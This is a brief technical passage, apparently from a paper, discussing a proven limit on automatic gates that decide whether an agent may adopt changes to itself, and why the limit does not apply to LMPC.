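Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) also prove a limit on any such test in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. If an automatic gate must always decide whether an agent may adopt a proposed change to itself, and the programs involved can be arbitrary, the gate will accept some changes that aren't improvements or reject some that are. This limit doesn't apply to LMPC, because it compares plans of fixed length in one exact model rather than judging arbitrary programs, and it can always fall back on a stored run. An agent's operator can ensure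 that every accepted change is an improvement by rejecting any change that lacks a proof of improvement, but for a program that writes free text, this may mean rejecting nearly all of them.
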